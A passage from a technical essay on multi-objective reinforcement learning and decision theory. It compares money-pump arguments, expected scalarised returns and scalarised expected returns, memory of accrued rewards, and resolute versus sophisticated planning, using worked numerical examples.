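- By separability, the agent should choose after heads as it would if it had started there, with only (10, 0) and (4, 4) on offer.
- The agent should therefore prefer the plan containing (4, 4) exactly when it prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0).

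The second step is the contentious one. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, defines behaviour at a later choice without reference to earlier plans, and notes that this makes the agent dynamically consistent by construction. An agent that cares what would have happened on tails has no reason to accept that definition. The LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* uses this objection to argue that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps, since an agent can violate it and still be safe if it carries out its original plan. The essay claims that sophisticated agents are also safe, because they never form a plan they will later abandon.

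### A pump that foresight does not stop

Even sophisticated agents can be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a money pump that takes something from an agent that foresees every offer and never departs from its plan. The exploiter knows nothing that the agent doesn't, so the loss can't be attributed to the exploiter having better information.

With the numbers used above, the pump runs as follows:

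1. The agent holds the ticket that pays (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails.
2. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away in return for 2 units of each objective.
3. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader offers (4, 4) in exchange for the (10, 0).
4. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the trader makes no further offer.

The agent knows that after heads it would accept the swap, because accepting scores 4 and declining scores 0. If it refuses to pay at the start, it will therefore end up with (4, 4) on heads and (0, 10) on tails, which averages (2, 7) and scores 2. If it pays, it will end up with (8, −2) on heads and (−2, 8) on tails, which averages (3, 3) and scores 3. So the agent pays to avoid an offer that it was free to decline. Had it refused both offers, it would have had 2 more units of each objective whichever way the coin landed.

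This is a loss in every possible case, which makes it more serious than the sophisticated agent's loss in the re-toss game. The argument that it reveals irrational preferences relies on these assumptions:

- The agent predicts its later choices and trusts itself to choose rationally at any point that it can reach by rational choices.
- At each choice it considers only what can still happen.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it would still prefer it after some small loss. (Otherwise the trader could not charge anything.)
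- A rational agent does not knowingly pay for something it could keep by walking away.
- Preferences that lead to exploitation in some possible situation are irrational, even if nobody ever creates that situation.

The assumption about foresight is weaker than it looks, because the trader leaves as soon as the agent pays, so the agent never has to predict how it would behave after making an irrational move. Resolute agents avoid exploitation by rejecting the assumption about what can still happen, but Gustafsson considers this irrational.

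The last assumption can be doubted for a different reason. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, constructs a pump against sophisticated agents with circular preferences, but denies that being open to it proves such preferences irrational. Gustafsson holds that a pump is a test of the preferences and need not be a workable way to make money. He cites an experiment in which people did not let others pump them indefinitely. That result doesn't matter for the test, because if people change their preferences to stop the losses, they have accepted the argument's conclusion.

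Gustafsson's simplest pump requires a strict reversal, like the one between (10, 0) and (4, 4). When mixing in a third lottery only turns a preference into indifference, the argument also needs completeness, transitivity and a principle about dominated gambles. People with Allais preferences need not have a strict reversal of the simple kind, and for them Gustafsson adapts Raiffa's reasoning. A fair coin decides which of two gambles the agent receives:

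| Coin | The agent receives | It would pay to swap this for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | $1 million for certain |

Before the coin lands, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If it would make both swaps, these chances are unchanged, but it pays the fees. An agent that foresees this pays a smaller fee at the start to prevent the swaps, although it could refuse them for free.

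### Paying not to know

The same agent may pay to avoid learning something. Suppose the coin has landed but a cup covers it, and the trader offers another toss at the usual fee of 1 unit of each objective. Without looking, the agent values its ticket at 5 and a new toss at 4, so it refuses. If it looks, it finds a prize that scores 0 and buys the toss. A sophisticated agent foresees this and will give up anything less than 1 unit of each objective to keep the coin covered. It will pay the same amount for a device that stops it from accepting the trader's offer.

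This would normally be a mistake for an expected utility maximiser. In 1967, I. J. Good published a theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of decision theory. The theorem assumes dynamic consistency, which the SER agent lacks. It also assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, so even an expected utility maximiser may do better without some information when an opponent reacts to its choices.

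Paying to stay ignorant or to be restrained is not foolish in itself if the agent is right about what it would otherwise do. But the Sirens' song would change what Ulysses wants, whereas the SER agent keeps the same rule throughout and changes its choice only because it has seen how a coin landed. The agent is exploited when the trader creates the temptation in order to sell protection from it.

### What the exploiter must know and control

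The trader in these examples has unusual powers, which Green (1987) sets out in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*. The trader must know the agent's preferences and be able to split a risk into stages the agent can observe and offer exchanges between them. Green's agents hold gambles over money and accept any exchange they prefer at the time.

Green proves that for any such agent that violates independence, there is some uncertain starting wealth from which the outsider can sometimes take money and never has to pay any. This requires the outsider to observe the outcome of the agent's original gamble and adapt its offers accordingly. An outsider that cannot do this may still leave the agent with a worse distribution of outcomes, but the agent will sometimes gain money.

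When the agent's starting wealth is certain, the outsider can lead it to a dominated result only if it sometimes prefers a mixture of two prospects to both of them, so violating independence is not enough. An agent that wants balance on average has this preference. Suppose a naive SER agent with the minimum rule owns (4.9, 4.9) for certain. It will swap this for the coin ticket, which averages (5, 5). Once the coin has landed, its prize scores 0, so it will swap again for a certain (0.1, 0.1). The two trades leave it with 4.8 fewer units of each objective, whichever way the coin fell.

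Foresight stops this pump because the agent sees that taking the ticket will leave it with (0.1, 0.1), so it keeps what it has. The protection extends to every SER agent with a concave rule, the type Kim and colleagues describe as typical because it promotes balance. Under such a rule, a mixture of prospects that each score at least 4.9 also scores at least 4.9. An agent that starts with a guaranteed (4.9, 4.9) can therefore work backwards and always secure a prospect that scores at least that much, whatever offers follow. An exploiter can make such an agent pay for nothing only if the agent already holds a gamble.

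Some preferences can be exploited only if the agent starts out holding a gamble. Agents in an uncertain world usually do, so these preferences are still a concern. But Green concludes that the case against them is weaker, because it depends on whether the particular gambles that make them exploitable occur.

### Which rules are exposed

Non-linear rules differ in which axiom they violate, and an exploiter needs a different method for each violation.

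| Rule | What fails | What an exploiter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any u under ESR, with memory of past rewards | None of the axioms | Nothing of this kind |
| Minimum, product or threshold applied to average returns | Independence | Sell protection from a later offer |
| Strict lexicographic order on average returns | Continuity | Charge for tiny chances, at some risk |
| Lexicographic order that ignores small differences | Transitivity | Charge without using any chance events |
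| Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution | A single ranking for all menus | Add and remove options |

The third criterion that Mertens and colleagues discuss applies u to the reward at every step. It is as safe as ESR because it turns the list of rewards into one ordinary reward, and the agent maximises the expected total.

The re-toss also works on an agent that multiplies its average returns. If its coin paid (9, 1) or (1, 9), it would score either prize at 9 and a new toss, after the fee, at 16. An agent with a threshold rule is vulnerable too. Suppose it maximises the first objective subject to an average of at least 5 on the second, and holds the ticket that pays (10, 0) or (0, 10), which just meets that floor. After heads, the agent holds (10, 0), which is below the floor, so it would accept (0, 5) instead. That swap would reduce its average on the first objective from 5 to 0. To prevent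 the offer, it will pay up to 5 units of the first objective in advance. The exploiter can't charge in the second objective, because any such payment would take the agent below the floor.

A strict lexicographic order is non-linear but never produces the reversal that these pumps depend on. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and consistent with independence exactly when they rank lotteries lexicographically by a list of expected utilities. A list with one entry gives ordinary expected utility. Longer lists violate only continuity, the axiom that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

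A lexicographic agent that ranks the first objective highest will buy another toss after tails, since this raises its average on that objective from 0 to 4. But it had planned to do so, and the plan raises its overall average on that objective from 5 to 7, so the trader is selling it something it wants.

Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. A lexicographic agent that holds (0, 10) will give up 5 units of the second objective for a one-in-a-million chance of one more unit of the first. It will almost certainly end up with (0, 5). The trader can make the chance as small as he likes and still take 5 units, but he always runs some risk of having to deliver the prize. Gustafsson accepts that the principle needed to criticise this behaviour may be less plausible than the one against accepting a sure loss. If the first objective really matters infinitely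 more, the agent may be right to make this trade.

This protection disappears if the agent ignores small differences on the first objective. Rabinowicz shows that priority rules with imperceptible differences can produce circular preferences. For instance, suppose the second objective decides whenever two options differ by no more than 1 on the first. The agent then prefers (0, 2) to (1, 1), (1, 1) to (2, 0), and (2, 0) to (0, 2). *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump for such cycles that works despite foresight. An agent that holds (0, 2) faces up to three offers, and the trader leaves as soon as it accepts one:

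1. Exchange (0, 2) for (0, 1.5).
2. Exchange (0, 2) for (1, 1).
3. Exchange (0, 2) for (2, 0).

The agent would accept the third offer if it got that far. Knowing this, it would accept the second, because it prefers (1, 1) to (2, 0). Knowing that it would accept the second, it accepts the first, because it prefers (0, 1.5) to (1, 1). It gives up half a unit to keep something it could have kept without any loss, and the example involves no coin toss.

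Bargaining rules can also fail because their results may depend on options that nobody chooses. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each objective the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that in a wet year the reservoir operator can choose (20, 0), (0, 10) or any mixture of the two. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash solutions are both (10, 5), half the maximum on each objective. If a fault then limits power to 10 units, (10, 5) is still available and is still the Nash solution. But the maximum for power has fallen to 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (6.7, 6.7).

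Neither of these points dominates the other, so a single change does not leave the operator clearly worse off, but repeated changes can. If the operator will give up a little of both objectives to reach whichever point its rule currently selects, an exploiter who controls the limit can lift it, take a little of both in exchange for the move to (10, 5), restore the limit, and take a little more for the move back. Hammond's theorem excludes such rules even without uncertainty, because an agent can avoid predictable regret in every decision tree only if it has a single ranking that does not depend on which options are available.

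## The case for scoring complete outcomes and remembering the past

An agent can avoid the losses described above without adopting fixed weights or committing to a plan, but it must apply u to each complete return vector, as ESR does, and remember what it has received so far. On this view, a non-linear rule is an ordinary preference about how an episode turns out. Wanting good results on both objectives in the same episode is like valuing a left shoe only if it comes with the right one, and both preferences are consistent with expected utility theory.

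The view suits decisions that happen only once. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a rescue robot on a single mission, a public budget that cannot be recovered once spent, and the world's response to climate change.

### Carrying past rewards forward

Standard planning methods work backwards from the end of an episode. In each state they pick the action with the best sum of immediate reward and future value, ignoring what came before. This fails when u is non-linear. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) describes an agent that multiplies its two totals and has already collected (0, 10). If it looks only ahead, it prefers adding (1, 1) to adding (10, 0), although (10, 0) would bring the product of its totals to 100 and (1, 1) would bring it only to 11.

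The agent should therefore score the totals it will end up with. Suppose it has taken k steps and accrued the reward vector x. Let G′ be the return from this point on, discounted as if the episode were starting now. The score of a continuation is then

E[u(x + γᵏG′)]

The factor γᵏ gives later rewards the same weight that they had when the agent first made its plan. Peng and colleagues prove that an agent can find its best policy by working backwards over augmented states, as long as it also keeps count of the steps. In an episode of T steps, the recursion is

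V_T(s, x) = u(x)

V_k(s, x) = max over actions a of E[V_{k+1}(s′, x + γᵏr)]

where r is the reward vector that the action pays and s′ is the next state. The agent applies u once, when the episode ends. It doesn't need its full history, because u depends only on the totals, and the probabilities of future rewards depend only on the state and the action.

This agent also keeps to its plans, because under ESR whatever is best within a branch is also best for the whole plan. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents therefore do equally well. The naive agent never lowers its score by re-planning, the sophisticated agent foresees no later choices it would want to prevent, and the resolute agent needs no resolve to carry out its plan.

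An agent that leaves out γᵏ can change its mind because of that error alone. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent uses the minimum rule. After one step it has (3, 0) and must choose between (0, 8) and (1, 5). Measured from the start, the next reward counts half, so the options lead to (3, 4) and (3.5, 2.5), and the agent plans to take (0, 8). If it instead adds the next reward at full value when the time comes to choose, it compares (3, 8) with (4, 5) and takes (1, 5). The action rule in Chouaki and colleagues' learning algorithm adds accrued return to predicted future return without this factor. That is exact only if nothing is discounted or the agent rescales its record at every step.

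The augmented state also allows a designer to replace the vector of rewards with a single number. At each step, the agent receives the change in u:

u(accrued totals after the step) − u(accrued totals before it)

Without further discounting, these payments add up to u(G) minus a constant, so an agent that maximises their expected sum also maximises ESR. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the state space stays fixed, no Markovian reward can reproduce even the risk aversion of an agent with one objective. Adding the accrued total to the state removes that obstacle. When u is linear, these payments do not depend on the accrued total.

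The technique is also used outside multiobjective problems. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites 2014 work by Bäuerle and Rieder, who also added information to the state to optimise an expected utility. Economists considered a similar problem earlier. Donaldson and Johnsen (1985), in *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans*, let a consumer's preferences depend on past consumption and worked out what form those preferences must take for her to keep to her plans.

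### What an agent loses by forgetting

The recursion shows what the record is worth in Vamplew and Foale's example, where chance decides whether the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4). Under the minimum rule, the agent's second choice has these values:

| Accrued so far | Choose (4, 0) | Choose (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (8, 0), scores 0 | (4, 4), scores 4 |
| (0, 4) | (4, 4), scores 4 | (0, 8), scores 0 |

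With the record, the agent always scores 4. Without it, an agent that chooses (4, 0) with probability p complements the first reward with probability

½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

so it averages 2 whatever p is.

An SER agent with the same u does not need the record here. If it picks its second reward by a coin toss, it averages (4, 4), which it scores at 4. Roijers and colleagues show that, in discounted problems with no fixed end, mixtures of deterministic stationary policies can match or beat any other policy's average return. An SER agent that is allowed to randomise therefore does not need to remember its rewards in these problems. An agent needs that memory when it cares about balance within each episode.

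Some designers will not allow randomisation. Roijers and colleagues give the example of clinical treatment, where it may be wrong to decide by tossing a coin. White proved in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) that, among policies that do not randomise, one that changes over time can dominate a stationary policy that no other stationary policy dominates. The state that offers (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) illustrates this if the choice repeats for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows:

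| Policy | Return vector | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Always take (3, 0) | (30, 0) | 0 |
| Always take (0, 3) | (0, 30) | 0 |
| Always take (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Alternate, starting with (3, 0) | (15.8, 14.2) | 14.2 |

The last row comes from the formulas 3/(1 − γ²) and 3γ/(1 − γ²), which here equal 3/0.19 and 2.7/0.19. The compromise of always taking (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal among the three stationary policies, but alternating beats it on both objectives, as it does for any discount factor above 0.5.

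Suppose the agent restarts the alternating plan at every step because the state doesn't record that it has already begun. The plan's first action yields (3, 0), so the agent repeats that action forever. Its total is (30, 0), which scores 0 under the minimum rule. An agent that has recorded its first (3, 0) can see that restarting would be a mistake. Its total will be (15.8, 14.2) if it moves on to (0, 3) and keeps alternating, but about (17.2, 12.8) if it restarts the plan, even if it never restarts again.

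A step counter would also prevent this mistake, but it would not help in Vamplew and Foale's example. They list fully deterministic environments as a special case in which a policy may not need the record, because the accrued reward is then the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. That reasoning does not hold in White's example, which is fully deterministic but has the agent repeatedly return to the same state with different totals.

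Peng and colleagues' robot taxi example has the same feature. The taxi starts in neighbourhood A with time for three actions. Driving between neighbourhoods takes one action, so the taxi can give three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. To balance the two neighbourhoods, it should give one ride in A and then drive to B.

The agent's preferences do not change in either example. The restarting agent departs from its plan because it lacks information, and it follows the plan if it gets that information.

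An agent that remembers the past can make different choices from the same state and the same menu while its preferences between complete outcomes stay the same. In Vamplew and Foale's example, it takes (0, 4) in some episodes and (4, 0) in others, which may look fickle to an outsider who sees only states and choices. But a trader couldn't sell it a swap and then sell it the reverse. If the agent has accrued (4, 0) and is about to receive another (4, 0), it will pay to receive (0, 4) instead. It won't then pay to swap back, because that would return its score to 0 or less.

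### Rewards after deployment

Memory has a practical drawback that Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning, so its designers can switch off the reward signal once it follows a fixed policy in an unchanging environment. An agent that relies on augmented states must keep receiving rewards for as long as it operates, even after it stops learning, because it needs them to update its record of past rewards.

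Keeping track of accrued reward is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the software that computes rewards in training is still available afterwards. It is harder for robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes, open doors or handle liquids sometimes use thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers to work out the rewards, although the robot acts on what it sees. A single-objective robot can work without that equipment after training, but a robot that needs its accrued reward must take the equipment with it. If a sensor then fails, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even though it can still see.

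Vamplew and Foale propose a learned reward model, which predicts the reward for each step from the state, the action and the next state. Such a model should be easier to build than one trained on human preferences, because the true rewards are available during training. But it cannot recover information that the state does not contain. Vamplew and Foale extend their example by adding a safe option at the start that always gives a total of (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this option, because the random route scores 4. If the rewards are hidden, the model predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), in every episode. The agent never encountered this value in training and cannot tell which second reward would complement the first. If it keeps its old policy, it scores 2 on average, while the safe option would have given it 3.

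The best policy therefore depends on what the agent can observe later. Vamplew and Foale conclude that, if the designer knows that rewards will be hidden after deployment, the agent should train on the model's rewards from the start. This works in their example, where the model predicts totals of (6, 2) or (2, 6) for the random route. Both totals score 2, so the agent learns to take the safe route.

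It would not work everywhere, however, because average rewards can hide the imbalance that the agent wants to avoid. Suppose that one action ends the episode with (6, 0) or (0, 6) at random, and another ends it with (2, 2). The model's estimate for the random action is (3, 3). An agent trained on the model's scores will choose the random action because it scores 3 rather than 2 in the model, although it scores 0 in every real episode. Peng and colleagues note that, in general, a learner can replace random rewards with their averages when u is linear but not when it is non-linear, so they assume that each action in each state gives a fixed reward. It would be safer to let the policy see only the estimated record it will have after deployment, but to score its training episodes with the true rewards. Vamplew and Foale hint at a similar approach when they compare the problem to training with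 privileged information, in which a learner uses information during training that the finished policy will not have.

### Planning with a larger state

The record also multiplies the number of situations the agent must plan for. Roijers and colleagues warn that converting a non-linear problem into an ordinary one can enlarge the state space so much that the problem remains intractable. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes exact optimisation of Nash welfare (the product rule) as intractable and leaves open what approximation guarantee is possible.

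Peng and colleagues provide a guarantee for a broad class of rules. Their algorithm runs the recursion above but rounds each accrued total down to a multiple of some small number α. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 on each objective. With d objectives and T steps, the running time grows in proportion to

|S|² × |A| × (T/α)ᵈ

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is far better than planning for every possible history, which takes time that grows like |S|ᵀ. But the number of objectives is in the exponent. In an episode of 100 steps with totals rounded to whole numbers, two objectives give about 10,000 possible records for each state, and five give about 10 billion.

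Greater precision makes this worse. Each rounding can lose almost α on each objective, and the losses can add up over the episode. With two objectives, guaranteeing a score within 1 of the best under the minimum rule would require an α of about 0.01, and so about 100 million records per state. The calculations for different records can run in parallel, and Peng and colleagues found that the algorithm ran about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor. They also report good results with much coarser rounding than the guarantee requires.

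The guarantee applies only if u is smooth, meaning that a small enough change in the totals always makes only a small change in the score. The minimum rule meets this condition, but a threshold rule with a fixed penalty does not. If the floor is 50 and rounding reduces a total of 50 to 49.9, the agent treats an episode that met the floor as a failure.

Chouaki and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing every possible record by learning to predict the whole distribution of future returns for each action. It then shifts that distribution by what the agent has accrued before applying u. Their convergence proof also requires u to be smooth enough that γK is below 1, where K is the most that u can change when the totals change by one unit. For the minimum, K is 1, so the condition holds whenever there is any discounting. For the product of two totals that range up to 10, K is 10, so the condition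 usually fails. But dividing that product by 100 reduces K to 0.1 without changing any preferences, so the condition is a poor guide to which preferences are hard to learn.

An agent that plans approximately may also look inconsistent. If it computes one policy and follows it, it sticks to a single plan, though perhaps not the best one. If it recalculates as it goes, with new errors each time, it may switch between plans with similar scores. Each switch can lower the score it achieves by up to twice the largest error in its estimates. This is a reason to compute more accurately, but not an objection to the agent's preferences.

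### How much to include in an outcome

Critics of ESR object that it gives no credit for a fair chance. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine, the minimum rule scores a coin toss between them at 0, the same as handing the dose to one of them without a toss. A defender can reply that the fairness of the procedure is part of what happened, and add it to the return vector as a third objective.

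There are independent reasons to describe outcomes richly. In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Schwarz argues against valuing a course of events by adding up a separate utility for each stage. Eleven stages worth 1 each add up to more than a single stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every number should make no difference on the usual understanding of utility, but it reverses the ranking, since the long sequence now totals −11 and the short one 8. Averaging also has problems, since it ranks a long life at −10 per stage above a single stage at −11. Schwarz concludes that the outcome should be the entire sequence of stages, with a utility that need not divide into parts. ESR goes some way towards this, since it still adds up the rewards on each objective but scores the totals together.

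However, rich enough descriptions of outcomes can make any behaviour look consistent. Alex, who paid three dollars to trade his way from computer C back to computer C, had circular preferences among computers. But if "C after a round of trades" and "C without any trades" are different outcomes, he may have paid for the history he liked best. The SER agent that changed its mind after the coin toss also looks consistent if (4, 4) after a toss counts as a different outcome from (4, 4) in the original plan. Similarly, a designer can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. If outcomes can be described this freely, knowing only that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't let us predict what it will do.

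This objection defeats some uses of expected utility theory, but not the case for ESR with objectives chosen in advance. Once the designer has fixed the return vector and u, the theory makes testable predictions. If two histories lead to the same state at the same step with the same accrued totals, the agent must rank its options in the same way after both. For example, it cannot choose (10, 0) over (4, 4) after heads when tails would have given (0, 10), but choose (4, 4) when tails would have given (10, 0). A resolute SER agent with the minimum rule does this. To explain its behaviour as ESR, an observer would have to redefine the outcome afterwards to include the prize on the other side of the coin.

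A designer can add objectives in advance, but each one enlarges the record and requires a reward signal that works after deployment. In the 100-step example, a third objective multiplies the number of records per state by about 100. These burdens favour short descriptions, which can omit things that matter. For example, a worker's total exposure to a toxic substance over a month does not show whether most of it came on a single day, and Mertens and colleagues treat a large dose in one day as a separate harm.

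## The case for choosing a plan and keeping it

Scoring complete outcomes protects an agent from exploitation, but an agent that wants its objectives to balance on average would be pursuing a different goal if it switched from SER to ESR. Defenders of resolute choice propose that such an agent protect itself by keeping to the plan with the best average result.

The argument that agents who violate independence can be led to pay a trader relies on separability, which a resolute agent rejects. Defenders of resolute choice disagree about whether keeping the plan requires the agent to overcome a temptation.

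### Acting on a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the fullest account of resolute choice in his 1990 book. Lotito explains resolute choice with an agent that prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 66 per cent chance of nothing, so these preferences violate independence.

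The agent can immediately take a gamble that pays $2,401 with a 34 per cent chance and $1 otherwise. Or it can go on, with a 66 per cent chance of getting nothing and a 34 per cent chance of reaching a choice between the certain $2,400 and the gamble on $2,500.

| Chooser | What it does | What it gets overall |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on, planning to gamble, then takes the certain $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
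| Sophisticated | Foresees this and settles at once | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Goes on and gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

At the start, the agent ranks the resolute result first and the naive result last. McClennen argues that each chooser gives up a different condition. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser gives up the condition that a plan is worth the same whether the agent carries it out choice by choice or fixes everything with one decision at the start. It would go on and gamble if a machine could make the later choice for it. The resolute chooser keeps both conditions and gives up separability.

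According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best, even if this does not recommend the best act at every moment. An agent that can keep to its plan when the later choice arrives has access to prospects that a sophisticated agent must rule out. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) describes another of McClennen's arguments, which treats the agent at different times as a series of selves. These selves can cooperate on a plan if the earlier and later ones can all expect to gain from keeping it.

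That condition holds in the money pump that works despite foresight. The resolute agent refuses every offer, so its later self has 2 more units of each objective than the sophisticated agent's, whichever way the coin lands. The condition fails in Lotito's example, where the self that reaches the later choice gives up a guaranteed $2,400 that it prefers, to follow a plan that looked good earlier. It also fails in the coin tree, where the resolute agent passes up (4, 4) for a prize that scores only 1. Mutual gain is therefore a good reason to keep a plan when an exploiter would otherwise impose a sure loss on the agent, but a weaker reason when the plan only improves the average.

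The appeal to the best way of deliberating also has an implication that many philosophers are reluctant to accept. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so drinking earns you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink. According to the encyclopedia, their conclusion is not widely accepted.

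Resolve also differs from outside restraint, such as Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Etchart-Vincent points out that anyone who relies on such restraint must give up money or something else to get it, and so remains open to a mild form of money pump. An agent that simply keeps its plan gets the same result without giving anything up.

### Counting risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, arrived at the same behaviour without requiring willpower. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. When Benjamin loses the toss, he reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. He asks her to toss again, but she replies, "You had your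 chance!"

Benjamin is asking for another toss, which is what the trader in the re-toss game sells. The mother refuses because she still takes his earlier chance of winning into account. In Machina's terms, a risk she has already run is used up but still relevant. When the agent faces a later choice, it should therefore apply its original rule to the whole prospect, including the branches that can no longer occur.

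For an SER agent, this can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability, judged from the start, of reaching the present choice. Let c be what the closed branches contributed to the average return, which is the sum of their return vectors multiplied by their probabilities. An option with expected return x then scores

u(c + px)

In the re-toss game, the coin has landed heads and the agent holds (10, 0). Tails would have given (0, 10), so c is (0, 5) and p is ½. Keeping the prize gives (5, 5) overall, which scores 5 under the minimum rule. Another toss averages (4, 4) after the fee, which gives (2, 7) overall and scores 2, so the agent refuses it. The agent also refuses to swap its prize for a certain (4, 4), since that also gives (2, 7). It knows in advance that it will refuse another toss, so the trader cannot sell it protection from that offer.

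An ESR agent's record contains only rewards it has received, while Machina's agent also counts those it would have received if chance events had turned out differently.

Lotito treats Machina's agent and McClennen's as the same kind of agent, because they make the same choices. Etchart-Vincent distinguishes them because McClennen's agent must resist a real temptation, whereas Machina's agent is not tempted, since it already prefers the plan at the later choice. The two agents also differ in the toxin puzzle. Machina's proposal gives you no reason to drink, since no closed branch makes a day of illness better than a day of health.

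Etchart-Vincent found only a handful of experiments on whether people count closed branches or keep to their plans, and in those, people mostly did neither. This is evidence about human psychology, and a designer who wants an artificial agent to count closed branches can write them into its scoring rule.

### Updating the rule

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, sees a problem with both proposals. A decision maker who acts in a certain way only because an earlier judgement required it is a "slave" of the past and is not thinking in the present. Hayashi wants later judgements to agree with earlier ones but also to make sense on their own. The rule should therefore keep its general form as events unfold, with only its weights and other settings changing.

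One family of rules that meets this requirement scores a policy at

−(a₁e^(−λU₁) + … + aₙe^(−λUₙ))

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility, aᵢ is that person's weight and λ measures aversion to inequality. Each person's expected utility is the sum of what the closed branches contributed and what the open branches still offer. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the contribution of the closed branches can be absorbed into the weight. Once an event E has occurred, the new settings are

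new aᵢ = aᵢ × e^(−λ × P(not E) × i's expected utility if not E), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

new λ = λ × P(E)

A person who stood to gain a lot on the closed branches now counts for less. Suppose that Machina's mother values the treat at 1 for either child, starts with equal weights and has a λ of 2. Before the toss, tossing the coin scores −0.37 and giving the treat directly to either child scores −0.57. The coin then lands in Abigail's favour. Benjamin would have received the treat on the closed branch, which had an even chance of occurring, so his weight falls until Abigail's is about 2.7 times as large, and λ falls to 1. Giving Abigail the treat now scores −0.54, tossing again scores −0.61, and giving it to Benjamin scores −0.83. The mother can therefore justify giving Abigail the treat by her current rule, without citing any promise.

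Other rules lose attractive features when made consistent with earlier judgements, as Hayashi shows with the minimum rule. In the coin tree, the plan would have given (1, 9) on tails. After heads, the consistent version of the minimum rule therefore ranks an option (x₁, x₂) by the smaller of x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 9. It ranks (9, 1) above (4, 4), as planned, but it no longer treats the two objectives alike, since (9, 1) scores 10 and (1, 9) scores 2. Its rankings also depend on scale. It ranks (9, 1) above (10, 0) but (0.9, 0.1) below (1, 0), even though the second pair of options is the first divided by ten.

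After heads, this agent chooses in favour of the first objective because the second would have done well on tails. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the agent favours the first objective in general. Hayashi proves that, under conditions that lead to either the exponential rules above or weighted sums, only weighted sums can agree with earlier judgements while ignoring what would have happened on branches that can no longer occur.

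### A couple choosing where to live

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant defends the same behaviour for an agent whose parts want different things. Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" ranks gambles by a weighted geometric mean of the parts' expected utilities. With two parts of equal weight, this is the same as ranking gambles by the product of the two expected utilities, which is SER with the product rule.

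The main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who act as one agent and must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California that he would like far more than either. The utilities below are illustrative, not Garrabrant's.

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Boston | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| California | 4 | 20 | 80 |

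If California is not a possibility, the couple chooses Boston. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob gets the job, in which case they will move to California. They need a plan for the 20 per cent chance that he doesn't.

| Plan if there is no job | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3 = 16.6 | 73.04 |
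| Boston | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 7 = 17.4 | 69.6 |

They plan on Atlanta. Bob already does so well on average that it is worth favouring Alice in the remaining cases.

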